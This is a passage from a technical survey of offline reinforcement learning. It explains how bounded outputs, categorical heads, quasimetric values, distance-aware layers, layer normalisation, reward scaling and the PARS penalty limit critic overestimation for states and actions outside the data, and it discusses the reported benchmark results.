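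The form also requires knowing the highest value in the task. When the reward is −1 per step until the goal, the highest value is 0, so the output becomes −‖φ(s)‖. If the ceiling is too low, the network gives the best states values close to the ceiling and can't rank them. If it is too high, the network can greatly overestimate unfamiliar states. For example, with the general limit of 100 as the ceiling for a task whose values lie between 0 and 1, every recorded state needs features of length 99 to 100, and an unfamiliar state with features of length 1.6 gets a value of 98.4.

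### Clipping and sigmoid outputs

The simplest way to cap the output is to clip it, replacing any value above V_max with V_max. A smooth version passes the network's raw output z through a sigmoid, V = V_max / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), or through a rescaled tanh. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) suggests a tanh for the critic's last layer, with the discounted sum of the largest possible rewards as the upper limit.

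Both versions weaken the training signal. When the raw output is above the ceiling, small changes to it don't change the clipped output, so the gradient is zero and training can't bring the raw output back into range. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore clips only the copy of the critic that supplies the targets, and leaves the critic that trains the policy unclipped. This keeps the targets within range, but the policy can still learn to favor actions that the unclipped critic overestimates.

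A sigmoid's gradient is small but nonzero when its input z is far from zero, about 0.0003 at z = 8. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, instead of squared error removes the problem of small gradients, because the gradient of the loss with respect to z is then the output minus the target. *AtomicRL* (2026) uses cross-entropy to train a network that estimates a robot's progress through a subtask. Each of several sigmoid outputs estimates whether the robot has passed a certain level of progress. The progress estimate is the fraction of these outputs above a threshold, so it is always between 0 and 1. For example, if seven of ten outputs are above the threshold, the estimate is 0.7.

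A ceiling stops value estimates from growing without limit during training, because no target can exceed r + γV_max. The critic can still settle at a value that is wrong by nearly the whole range while the loss stays steady. Engineers also can no longer detect divergence by watching for values that keep growing.

An unfamiliar state can still get the same value as the goal if the output is clipped, and a higher value if the output passes through a sigmoid. For example, if the sigmoid's input z is 4 at the goal, the goal gets a value of 0.98, while a state where z has extrapolated to 20 gets almost exactly 1.

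### Bounded, low outside the data, or correctly ranked

A critic's values can be bounded, fall with distance from the data, and rank states correctly. These are three separate properties, but people often describe all these designs as preventing overestimation without distinguishing the three. The made-up values below, for a task with a single reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, show how a critic can have some of these properties without the others.

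| State | True value | Linear output | Clipped at 1 | Falls towards 0 outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar, 50 steps from the goal | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Unfamiliar dead end | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar shortcut, 10 steps from the goal | 0.90 | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |

The clipped critic's output is bounded, but an agent that uses it to choose among predicted states by V alone would still prefer the dead end to any familiar state short of the goal. With the critic in the last column, the agent would avoid the dead end but also miss the shortcut. Ranking those two states correctly requires information about what happens there. An output formula can't supply that information, but one that matches the structure of the task can narrow the possibilities.

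### Categorical value heads

A categorical head treats value prediction as classification. The network gives probabilities p₁ to p_m to m fixed values, or bins, spaced evenly between v_min and v_max, and the estimate is their average:

V(s) = Σ pᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the value of bin i. An average can't leave the range of the numbers it averages, so the output is bounded on both sides. Training uses cross-entropy, so each target has to become a set of probabilities. With bins 0.1 apart, the "two-hot" method turns a target of 0.62 into a probability of 0.8 on the bin at 0.6 and 0.2 on the bin at 0.7. HL-Gauss spreads the probability over about six neighbouring bins in the shape of a bell curve.

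Categorical outputs date from 2017 work on predicting the whole distribution of returns. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) argued for using them simply as a better way to train ordinary value functions. On recorded play from 17 Atari games, training with HL-Gauss gave higher scores than training with squared error, and the scores stayed stable with prolonged training while those from squared error fell. In simulated grasping from 500,000 recorded episodes, peak performance was 67% higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error.

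Farebrother and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of their bounded categorical output to cross-entropy training, which handles noisy and shifting targets better. The ceiling doesn't seem to be the reason, because they saw no substantial gain, online or offline, when they kept the bounded output but trained it with squared error. Their main offline experiments also used conservative Q-learning, which may have left few runaway values for a ceiling to stop. All of these results measure the agent's performance, not its value estimates for unfamiliar states.

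In *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024) put the same head into three offline methods and, with one exception, left their other settings unchanged. ReBRAC penalises departures from the recorded actions, IQL is the implicit Q-learning described earlier, and LB-SAC takes the lowest estimate of an ensemble. The table shows average D4RL scores.

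| Method | Locomotion, squared error | Locomotion, categorical | AntMaze, squared error | AntMaze, categorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 89.4 |
| IQL | 74.1 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 16.5 |
| LB-SAC | 74.9 | 57.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

ReBRAC's critic had been diverging on some AntMaze tasks, and the categorical head fixed this. On the two datasets from the largest maze, ReBRAC's scores rose from 60.4 and 54.4 to 85.9 and 87.1, and varied much less between runs. However, Tarasov and colleagues also used larger training batches there, which the divergence had previously prevented, so the head may not account for all of the improvement.

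Switching to a categorical head can hurt performance. After the switch, IQL could no longer solve the medium and large AntMaze mazes. Its categorical critic also gave higher values on AntMaze than its squared-error critic, so a bounded critic isn't necessarily more cautious. Tarasov and colleagues found no consistent link between those higher values and the scores.

The choice of range also matters. Tarasov and colleagues set v_min and v_max to the lowest and highest discounted returns in the dataset, but a policy better than anything recorded may have true values above that ceiling. This could be why all three methods lost more than half their score on half-cheetah data from a random policy, where the best recorded return is low. In later tests, widening the range often helped, although in some cases narrowing it did.

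### Value functions for robot foundation models

Categorical heads are now common in value functions for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a value function with 201 bins between −1 and 0. The value is minus the expected number of steps to success, divided by the longest duration of the task. If the longest duration is 1,000 steps, a value of −0.3 means about 300 steps remain, and 0 means the task is done.

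Two other choices probably protect this system more than the ceiling does. First, the value network learns from the returns that actually followed each recorded moment, without bootstrapping, so its errors can't enter its own training targets. Second, the system uses the values to label recorded actions as better or worse than expected, then trains the policy on those labels. An overestimated state outside the recordings is unlikely to influence the robot, because the system doesn't search for high-value states. The full system more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks, but the only evidence about the value function itself is example episodes in which the value drops at visible mistakes.

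*GR-RL* (2025) examines value estimates more directly, on a robot that laces shoes for a single reward of 1. It compares two critics trained by the same algorithm, one that outputs a single number and one that predicts a distribution over returns. The single-number critic severely overestimated values, especially early in a run, where the reward signal is weak. The comparison used lacing runs, however, and doesn't cover states unlike the training data.

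O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) also used a categorical head in *DistAL*, and found HL-Gauss no better than plain cross-entropy. They changed the reward, rather than the output, to make values fall with distance from the data. The reward at each step is the negative of the average distance between the robot's camera image and the ten most similar images in the original policy's training set, measured on features from a vision network. Failed episodes get a large extra penalty, because otherwise a robot could score well by staying in familiar early states.

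They tested the resulting policies under seven kinds of disturbance, including moved cameras and changed lighting. Average success, including the undisturbed tasks, was 78.4%, compared with 77.2% for a reward based only on success or failure and 75.1% for the original policy. With rearranged objects, it was 64.0%, well below the original policy's 77.8%. These results measure how well the policies perform in unfamiliar conditions. The value network had trained on the robot's own deployment runs, including its failures, and the test doesn't show what values it gives outside those runs.

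Few researchers check whether a critic has false peaks just off the usual path. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) notes that the existing measures for robot value functions, such as whether values rise in the right order over an episode, mainly assess optimal runs. *SeeQ* (2026) judges how well its value functions generalise by setting their curves beside camera frames from shirt-hanging and grocery-packing runs. A critic could do very well on either test and still have a false peak.

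### Radial-basis value functions

Asadi, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Radial-Basis Value Functions for Continuous Control*, compute the value of an action from its distance to a set of reference actions, called centroids:

Q(s,a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(s) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−β‖a − aᵢ(s)‖)

For each state, the network outputs the centroids aᵢ(s) and their values vᵢ(s). The centroids nearest to an action get the most weight in its value estimate, and β sets how quickly the weights decline with distance. This design is meant to make the best action easy to find. With one-dimensional actions, the maximum is always at a centroid, and with more dimensions, the value at the best centroid is close to the maximum when β is large.

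Because Q is a weighted average, it can't exceed the highest vᵢ(s) for any action, so it can't keep rising past the last centroid. This ceiling doesn't make values fall, however. Suppose the centroids are −0.5 with a value of 0.4 and 0.5 with a value of 0.9, and β is 5. At a = 0.5, Q is 0.897. At a = 1, both weights have shrunk by the same factor, so Q is still 0.897, and Asadi and colleagues prove that it stays constant for all larger a.

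Without the division by Σwᵢ, the value would fall to about 0.07 at a = 1 in this example and towards 0 farther away, but the guarantee about finding the best action would no longer hold. The formula also measures distance to the centroids, which the network can place anywhere, including where there are no recorded actions. It covers only actions, so in an unfamiliar state the centroid values are ordinary network outputs with no ceiling.

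The tests used six simulated control tasks and measured return. The agents learned online, so the results say little about offline use.

### Values as distances to a goal

When the task is to reach a goal g at the lowest cost, the value is minus the cost of getting there:

V(s,g) = −d(s,g)

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proved that for optimal values, d is a quasimetric. It is never negative, it is 0 from a state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so d from s to g is never greater than the total through a third state. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ by direction, just as driving up a hill takes more energy than driving down. A network that can output only quasimetrics therefore gives values the right ceiling, 0, for every goal. The simpler, related form −‖φ(s)‖ has a single goal, at the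 point where all the features are zero.

Training maximizes the distance d between randomly paired states and goals, without bootstrapping, while keeping d(s,s′) no larger than the recorded cost of each transition. If the data contain steps from A to B and from B to C at a cost of 1 each, the triangle inequality limits d(A,C) to 2, and training raises it to that limit. Wang and colleagues proved that this recovers the optimal values when the dynamics are deterministic, but only for states and goals that the random pairs cover.

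A state outside the dataset never appears in a training pair, so training never pushes it away from the goal. The triangle inequality still gives partial protection. If a familiar state is 50 steps from the goal, and the network places an unfamiliar state 2 steps from the familiar one, it can't place the unfamiliar state closer than 48 steps to the goal. The network can give an unfamiliar state too high a value only if it also overestimates how hard that state is to reach. An agent that chooses actions using only V would still be drawn to such a state.

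Wang and colleagues compared learned values with true ones on a version of MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided position and velocity into a 160 × 160 grid, so they could compute the true value of every state, and trained on data from random actions. Their method reproduced the pattern of true values for one goal and for many. Q-learning generally failed with many goals, and its estimates improved with a quasimetric network but still missed the fine details. This comparison is much better evidence of accurate values than a benchmark score, although the published maps don't show which states the random actions missed. On D4RL's ball-in-a-maze tasks, the only evidence is the return, which was more than 37% higher than the best competitor's.

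The design doesn't suit tasks with rewards along the way, or values for a policy that isn't optimal, since those generally aren't quasimetrics.

### Output layers that measure distance from the data

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a prediction together with a variance, and the variance grows away from the training inputs. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) attaches an approximate one to a neural network, in a design called SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). Spectral normalisation limits how much each hidden layer can stretch its input, which helps to keep inputs that are far apart from ending up with the same features. The last layer then works with a list of random cosine functions of those features, ψ(s). *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025)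 writes out its variance as

ψ(s)ᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹ψ(s)

where Ψ stacks the lists for all the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. If ψ(s) has length 1 and the dataset contains the same list n times and nothing else, this comes to 1/(n + 1). With 99 copies the standard deviation is 0.1. For a list at right angles to everything in the data, it is 1.

A cautious critic could use the prediction minus one standard deviation. If the prediction is 0.6 for both states, the familiar state gets 0.5 and the unfamiliar one gets −0.4. This is the only design here whose formula contains a record of the training inputs, so it comes closest to making values fall with distance from the data. But the variance can't exceed the squared length of ψ(s), which is 1 here, so the penalty is at most 1 and would lower a false prediction of 8 only to 7. Combining the penalty with a ceiling would therefore make sense.

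The variance formula also doesn't include the targets, so a state that appears often in the data gets a low variance even if bootstrapping has carried errors from other states into its targets. The layer can therefore flag unfamiliar states, but it can't detect corrupted values at common ones.

Researchers have tested SNGP on unfamiliar inputs, unlike most of the alternatives, but for classification. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) reports that it detects such inputs better than an ordinary network and is about as accurate on familiar ones. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), it matches an ensemble and takes little more computation to run than one network, though it doesn't capture the disagreement between different networks that fit the data equally well. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian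 Deep Learning* (2021) adapted the layer to predict numbers, which a critic would need. Those experiments used fixed targets. A critic's targets move during training, so an engineer using the layer there would have to test whether its variance stays useful.

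## Layer normalisation, reward scaling and penalties outside the data range

Layer normalisation changes a critic's hidden layers so that it can no longer extrapolate linearly, whereas a ceiling in the output formula limits the critic's values without changing those layers. It makes training much more stable, particularly when data are scarce, but values outside the data can still be too high. PARS, a 2025 method, therefore combines layer normalisation with larger rewards and a penalty on impossible actions.

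### How normalisation stops linear growth

Layer normalisation takes the n outputs of a layer, h₁ to h_n, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each result by a learned gain gᵢ and adds a learned offset bᵢ:

gᵢ(hᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ

The gains usually start at 1 and the offsets at 0. Suppose a layer has the four outputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is √5, so the normalised outputs are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all four outputs were 100 times as large, the normalised outputs would be the same.

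Layer normalisation is usually applied between a layer's weighted sums and its ReLU units. On a straight path away from the data, the sums in the first layer grow in proportion to distance. Normalisation removes that growth, and far enough out the result depends only on the direction of the path. The critic's output therefore levels off instead of continuing to rise or fall. It can level off at a different value in each direction, and the dataset doesn't determine any of these values.

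### The limit on the critic's output

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, turned this into a bound. Write the critic as Q(s,a) = w · relu(ψ(s,a)), where ψ(s,a) is the list of normalised features and w is the last weight vector. Then

|Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖relu(ψ(s,a))‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ(s,a)‖ ≤ ‖w‖

The first step holds because the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. The second holds because ReLU only replaces negative numbers with 0, which can't increase the vector's length. The third holds if the normalised features have a length of at most 1.

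Standard layer normalisation gives a larger length. The squares of the four normalised outputs above add up to 4, and in general they add up to n, so the length is √n. For a layer of 256 units, the limit is 16‖w‖. The learned gains can raise it further, to

|Q(s,a)| ≤ max|gᵢ| √n ‖w‖

If the largest gain is 1.5 and ‖w‖ is 2, the limit is 48. Learned offsets and any constant term in the output layer add to this limit. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the same effect for RMSNorm, a variant that rescales a layer's outputs without recentring them. RMSNorm's outputs start on a sphere of radius √n and generally move off it as training changes the gains.

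The limit holds for every state and action, including those far from the data, but only while the weights are fixed. Training can increase both ‖w‖ and the gains, so the limit alone doesn't rule out divergence. The limit also doesn't depend on which values are possible in the task. In the grid, where no state is worth more than 1, a limit of 48 would still allow large errors.

Ball and colleagues expected that values for unseen actions would rarely be much higher than those in the data. The bound doesn't guarantee this either, because a dot product depends on the angle between the two vectors as well as their lengths. Suppose the features after ReLU have the same length everywhere, and the cosine of the angle between w and the features of a recorded state is 0.2. If that state has a value of 1, an unfamiliar state whose features point in the same direction as w gets a value of 5.

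Ball and colleagues illustrated the bound by training networks on points inside a circle of radius 0.5, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the predictions of an ordinary two-layer ReLU network kept rising, while those of a network with layer normalisation levelled off. This shows that normalisation changes the shape of the predictions, but not that it makes them more accurate. The true distance also keeps rising outside the circle, so the ordinary network was probably more accurate there.

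The main tests used RLPD, a method that trains an agent online while drawing half of each training batch from an existing dataset. In one test, the dataset held only 22 expert demonstrations for each of several tasks with a robotic hand. RLPD still did better than earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the tasks.

This is good evidence that normalisation prevents severe failures, although RLPD can also correct overestimates by acting, which an offline agent can't. Ball and colleagues didn't want to discourage unfamiliar actions, because some might be valuable. *WOMBET* (2026), which also moves from offline data to online training, uses the same bound and takes the minimum of several critics.

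### Why normalisation stabilises training

Layer normalisation bounds the size of the values. Self-excitation depends on how strongly an update at one input changes the output at another, and Yue and colleagues showed that layer normalisation limits this effect too.

Two parts of an ordinary two-layer network's kernel grow with distance from the data. One is the size of the hidden outputs, which layer normalisation keeps fixed. The other is the input, which multiplies the gradient of the first layer's weights. Layer normalisation also divides this gradient by a standard deviation that grows with distance. This cancels the input's growth, so the kernel stays below a constant.

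A bounded kernel could still be large enough to cause divergence, so the shape matters as well. When Yue and colleagues added normalisation to the network whose kernel ratio between (0.1, 0.2) and (4, 4) had been about 4.5, the kernel was highest at (0.1, 0.2) itself and fell with distance. In the earlier calculation with one recorded sample, reducing the ratio from 4.5 to 0.5 would change A from 3.455 to

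0.99 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.505

and the error would shrink instead of growing. Yue and colleagues proved that the kernel is bounded, but they describe the link from there to stable training as intuitive rather than rigorous.

They then compared several ways of regularising a critic on a walker dataset, each in an actor-critic method with no policy constraint. To simplify the analysis, they computed targets from the current critic instead of a moving average. Values diverged with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Layer normalisation kept the values stable. Weight normalisation, which separates a weight vector's length from its direction, also reduced the divergence.

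Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average over a training batch, made the values oscillate, probably because the critic and the target share these averages although their actions come from different distributions. The scores on the two datasets from a large AntMaze maze followed a similar pattern.

| Normalisation of the critic | Large maze, "play" data | Large maze, "diverse" data |
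|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Batch | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Weight | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Layer | 72.7 | 66.5 |

The placement of layer normalisation mattered on the play data. A critic with three hidden layers scored 0 with normalisation in the first layer only, 17.8 with it in the last layer only, and 72.7 with it in all three. On the diverse data, all three versions scored between 60 and 67. Every version bounds the critic's output for fixed weights, so the bound can't explain the differences on the play data. Removing the learned gains and offsets made no difference on either dataset, so an engineer can leave them out to get a tighter bound.

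### Results with scarce data

Yue and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the individual transitions in nine locomotion datasets, so training no longer directly updated the values of many next states. With 1% of the transitions, the existing offline methods scored only about 50 to 150 points in total across the nine tasks.

With reduced datasets, layer normalisation raised the total score for conservative Q-learning (CQL) from about 50 to 300, and for TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to recorded actions, from 70 to 228. It changed the scores little with the full datasets. A total of 300 is an average of only 33 per task, while leading methods average above 90 with the full datasets, so normalisation stabilises training but does not make up for the missing data.

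Another test on the large maze shows why a policy constraint can't always do the same job. Yue and colleagues used Diffusion Q-learning, which trains a diffusion model to choose high-valued actions while imitating the recorded ones, and varied the weight on imitation:

- With a weight of 0.5, the agent reached a decent score, but then its value estimates diverged and the score fell to zero.
- With a weight of 10, the values stayed stable, but the agent imitated the poor recorded behaviour so closely that it never found its way out of the maze.
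- With a weight of 0.5 and layer normalisation in the critic, the values were stable and the agent kept reaching the goal.

Over six AntMaze datasets, the normalised version averaged 80.8 at the end of training, compared with 29.6 for the original. Part of the gain came from a second change, which sampled successful episodes more often when training the policy. Without it, the average was 73.1. The original method's best scores during training averaged 75.4, so training had often produced a good policy and then made it worse. An engineer who could test policies during training might have saved the good ones, but offline users usually can't run those tests.

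### Bounded values can still attract the agent

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), which introduces PARS, argues that bounding the critic's values outside the data isn't enough for offline learning. If the critic levels off at 2 outside the data and the best recorded action is worth 1, the agent will still choose an unseen action. Offline training therefore needs values that stay level or fall as actions move away from the data.

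To check whether normalisation achieves this, the researchers trained critics with SARSA, so that errors at unseen actions couldn't enter the targets. They then trained a policy to find the highest-valued action in each recorded state, and measured the length of that action's vector as a fraction of the maximum possible.

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued, no normalisation | Highest-valued, layer normalisation |
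|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 62% | 95% | 94% |
| Pen twirling, cloned | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| AntMaze, small maze | 81% | 99% | 99% |
| AntMaze, largest maze | 81% | 98% | 98% |

Normalisation made almost no difference to where the highest values lay. With or without it, the policy chose actions near the limits of the action range. This supports the objection but doesn't show how much the critics overestimated those actions. The policy would still choose an action that the critic rated only slightly above the recorded ones, and that choice might do little harm. An extreme action may also sometimes be the best one.

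An agent that trains online can correct such errors, which probably explains why Ball and colleagues got good results with normalisation. In later tests, after 300,000 online steps, RLPD averaged about 96 on the six standard AntMaze datasets and PARS averaged about 98. The difference was much larger on the two tasks with the largest maze, where RLPD scored 8.8 and 40.0 and PARS scored above 86 on both.

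### Scaling rewards up

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c multiplies every true value by c and leaves the best policy unchanged. PARS sets c as high as 10,000 because this changes how the network generalises.

Suppose we approximate y = x between 0 and 1 with five equal flat steps, each as high as the line at its left end. The error is at most 0.2. For y = 5x, the same number of steps gives an error of up to 1, and we would need 25 steps to bring it back to 0.2. Similarly, a critic with larger targets has to distinguish nearby inputs more finely to keep its error small.

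Without layer normalisation, the network could meet this demand by making its features larger instead of more detailed. Normalisation prevents this by fixing their overall size. With more detailed features, an input outside the data has less in common with inputs inside it, so the kernel between them is smaller.

A new critic outputs values close to 0 everywhere, and training raises the values of recorded actions from there. If each update raises an unseen action's value 90% as much as a recorded action's, the unseen action's value reaches 90 when the recorded one's reaches 100. If each update raises it only 30% as much, it reaches 30, and the agent is unlikely to choose that action.

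The researchers did not prove this intuition, but they tested it on the circle example. With layer normalisation and c = 1, predictions outside the circle were still higher than those inside. With c = 100, they were noticeably lower, and the kernel between a point on the edge of the data and points outside had shrunk. Without normalisation, a larger scale did not help. The lower predictions were less accurate here because the true function keeps rising, but a cautious agent needs low predictions outside the data.

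In three AntMaze tasks, raising c from 1 to 100 reduced the share of dormant units, those with no activation, from 91–94% to 54–58%. The researchers take this as a sign that the critic's features had become more detailed. But a low share of dormant units is a weak sign of stability. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained large critics online without normalisation and found that the share of dormant units early in training did not predict which runs would diverge. Some critics with more than three quarters of their units dormant kept learning with stable values.

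Reward scaling also seems to help for reasons unrelated to unseen actions. The PARS researchers added layer normalisation and a reward scale of 1,000 to implicit Q-learning (IQL), and scores on three AntMaze datasets rose from 66.5 to 83.0, from 45.4 to 60.4 and from 13.3 to 36.6. IQL never evaluates unseen actions during training and learns its policy by imitating the better recorded ones, so lower values for unseen actions can't explain the gain. The more detailed critic probably estimated recorded actions better too, which may account for part of the benefit in PARS.

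The method also needs positive values. If the reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal, training pushes the values of recorded actions down from 0, and an unseen action whose value stays near 0 is rated above all of them. The researchers suggest adjusting the rewards to make them positive overall, but this can change the task. Adding 2 to every reward in this example would give the robot 1 per step until it reached the goal, so it would collect the most reward by never reaching it.

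### Penalising impossible actions

Reward scaling weakens the pull that raises values outside the data, and PARS adds a term that pushes them down. A simulated robot may accept only actions between −1 and 1 for each joint, but its critic can compute a value for any number. PARS samples actions far outside the permitted range and trains the critic to give them the lowest possible value:

E[(Q(s,a) − y)²] + α E[(Q(s,ã) − Q_min)²]

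The first term is the usual squared error on recorded actions, with Bellman target y. In the second term, ã is an impossible action and Q_min is c·r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward. In AntMaze, Q_min is 0.

For AntMaze, each component of ã is 1,000 to 2,000 times the permitted limit, in either direction. For the other tasks, it is 100 to 200 times the limit. No real action is this large, so this penalty, unlike a density penalty, never directly lowers the value of an action that might be good. It also requires no model of the behaviour policy.

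With layer normalisation, a distant penalty can affect the actions the robot can take because the critic's output levels off with distance. Penalising an action at 1,000 times the permitted limit lowers the level at which the output settles, and the output may approach that level much closer to the permitted range. If an ordinary critic extrapolated in a straight line from a value of 1 at the limit to 0 at 1,000 times the limit, its value would fall by only about 0.001 per unit, which is hardly noticeable within the permitted range.

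Suppose a first-layer unit adds a state component of 2 to the action. The action supplies a third of the sum when it is 1, 83% when it is 10, and 99.8% when it is 1,000. The input therefore shifts from depending on the state to depending only on the direction of the action, and much of this shift happens by the time the action reaches about 10. This explanation goes beyond the published argument, but it fits the results of combining the two techniques.

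Keeping the penalised region far from the permitted range also protects the estimates for real actions. When the researchers moved the region close to that range, scores fell, probably because the penalty interfered with the values of recorded actions. Scores differed little between distances of 100 and 1,000 times the limit.

The weight α also has a wide usable range. On four AntMaze datasets, scores changed by less than 3 points as α went from 0.001 to 0.1. On one medium-maze dataset, the score dropped from 92.0 to 72.5 when α was 0.0001, because the penalty was too weak, and to 40.5 when α was 1, because the penalty outweighed the fit to the data.

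### Benchmark results and tuning

PARS averaged 81.6 over eight AntMaze datasets. The best competing general-purpose offline methods were ReBRAC and MSG, which uses a large ensemble of critics. Both averaged 60.6. Methods designed for goal-reaching tasks came closer. The best of them, HIQL, averaged 75.3 and beat PARS on three of the eight datasets.

| Datasets | MSG | ReBRAC | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
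| Six standard AntMaze datasets | 80.5 | 76.9 | 89.2 |
| Two datasets from the largest maze | 0.8 | 11.6 | 58.9 |
| All eight | 60.6 | 60.6 | 81.6 |

Much of PARS's lead over MSG and ReBRAC comes from the largest maze. On the six standard datasets, PARS is no better than ReBRAC with a categorical head, which averaged 89.4 in tests by Tarasov and colleagues. An engineer who already uses ReBRAC might therefore get a similar gain by changing only the output layer and the batch size.

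PARS had smaller leads elsewhere. It averaged 79.9 on eight robotic-hand datasets, compared with 75.0 for ReBRAC, and 77.3 on twelve locomotion datasets, compared with 76.3 for the best competitor. On these tasks it used ten critics and took their minimum when training the policy. The ensemble improved its scores on them, but the number of critics mattered little in AntMaze.

The researchers trained PARS with and without normalisation and the penalty, at several reward scales, to separate the effects of the three components. The penalty helped by itself, but less as the reward scale increased. With normalisation, scores tended to rise with the reward scale, and adding the penalty raised them further. These results support using all three together. If only one change is possible, normalisation is the obvious choice, because reward scaling depends on it.

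The researchers tried about ten combinations of settings, and the chosen values differed between datasets. In AntMaze, the reward scale ranged from 100 to 10,000. This tuning gives PARS an advantage over a method that has to work without trial runs. But PARS still averaged 78.2 with a single setting for all eight datasets (a reward scale of 10,000, α = 0.001 and an imitation weight of 0.01), so tuning contributed only about 3 points of the 21-point lead PARS had over MSG and ReBRAC.

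### Errors that the penalty doesn't reach

The penalty applies outside the range of possible actions, so it works best at lowering values beyond the outermost recorded actions. It does little to correct values in the gaps between recorded actions. If the data contain actions around −0.5 and 0.5, the critic can still have a false peak at 0. The researchers rely on the ensemble of critics to correct such errors.

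The PARS penalty also applies only to impossible actions in recorded states, and PARS never trains on an unfamiliar state. The penalty can't be applied to a value function V(s), like the one that guided the robot arm in the kitchen, because V(s) has no action input.

An engineer could apply the same idea to states by training V to give its lowest value to joint angles or positions far beyond what is physically possible. With layer normalisation, this might lower the values of states beyond the edge of the data. But it wouldn't help with a kettle in an unfamiliar place on the counter, because every coordinate would still be within its normal range. The PARS experiments don't test penalties on states.

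### Normalising the weights as well

Since layer normalisation doesn't limit the weights, values can still grow during training. Bu and colleagues tested how much this matters in online training of a simulated walker. They made divergence likely by using critics with 2,048 units per layer and four updates for each step in the environment. By step 80,000, 17 of the 32 runs without normalisation had diverged, compared with none of the runs that used layer normalisation and the same random seeds.

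The normalised critics' values grew more slowly early in training, but the agents finished with a lower median return. Stable values don't guarantee a better policy, so an engineer who adds normalisation to an already stable critic should check that performance hasn't fallen.

Hyperspherical normalisation limits the weights directly. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it in SimbaV2, a network design that rescales each layer's features to a length of 1. After every update, SimbaV2 does the same to the weight vectors, so each weighted sum is at most 1. Separate learned factors then restore whatever scale the network needs.

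The input goes onto a sphere too. Rescaling it directly would lose information, since (1, 0) and (2, 0) would both become (1, 0). SimbaV2 therefore appends a constant, 3 by default, before rescaling:

- (1, 0, 3) becomes (0.32, 0, 0.95)
- (2, 0, 3) becomes (0.55, 0, 0.83)
- (1,000, 0, 3) becomes almost exactly (1, 0, 0)

Layer normalisation maps every input to a point on the same sphere, however extreme the input is, so the network never has to extrapolate to inputs of unlimited size. But an unfamiliar input can still land on a part of the sphere with no training data, where its estimated value is as uncertain as it would be without normalisation.

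Hyperspherical normalisation doesn't cap the value by itself, because the learned factors have no upper limit. SimbaV2 caps the value with a categorical head. It also divides rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary, or by a larger number when that is needed to keep returns within the head's range.

On 57 simulated control tasks, agents trained online with SimbaV2 averaged a normalised score of 0.892, compared with 0.780 for an earlier design that used layer normalisation. The sizes of SimbaV2's features, weights and gradients stayed steady during training, whereas those in the earlier design fluctuated widely. Removing input rescaling lowered the score to 0.809, and replacing the categorical loss with squared error lowered it to 0.846. A version with the categorical head and reward scaling but no hyperspherical normalisation did not benefit from more updates per step.

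These results are good evidence that online training is stable, but they don't show whether value estimates are low outside a fixed dataset. For offline tasks, Lee and colleagues added an imitation term and reported competitive scores on D4RL locomotion. Because this term keeps the policy close to recorded actions, the scores provide little evidence about the critic's estimates for other actions. *Momba* (2026) later applied the design to tasks with several competing rewards.

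PARS makes rewards much larger so that a critic trained with squared error has to learn more detailed features, whereas SimbaV2 keeps returns at a standard size so that gradients stay stable and targets fit within the categorical head's range. Multiplying rewards by 1,000 would push most targets outside that range. Widening the range by the same factor would bring them back, but each target's probabilities over the bins would then be the same as before scaling, and so would the critic's training. PARS's reward scaling therefore shouldn't be expected to help a critic with a categorical head.

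## Choosing a safeguard, setting its strength and testing it

A high benchmark score doesn't rule out false peaks in a critic on a new task, so engineers need to test the critic itself. Three useful tests need only the dataset or a simulator learned from it, and are worth running before any trial in the real environment.

### Comparing values with the possible range

The quickest test is to compute the critic's values for many inputs and look for any above r_max/(1 − γ), or above the task's own maximum if that is known. The inputs should include unfamiliar states, because a test on recorded states finds only the errors that have already spread to those states during training.

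Logging the lowest, average and highest values during training also helps. When an engineer retrains on a dataset that has already produced a good policy, *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of balancing a pole on a moving cart, suggests waiting until the logged values approach those of the successful run before starting trial runs.

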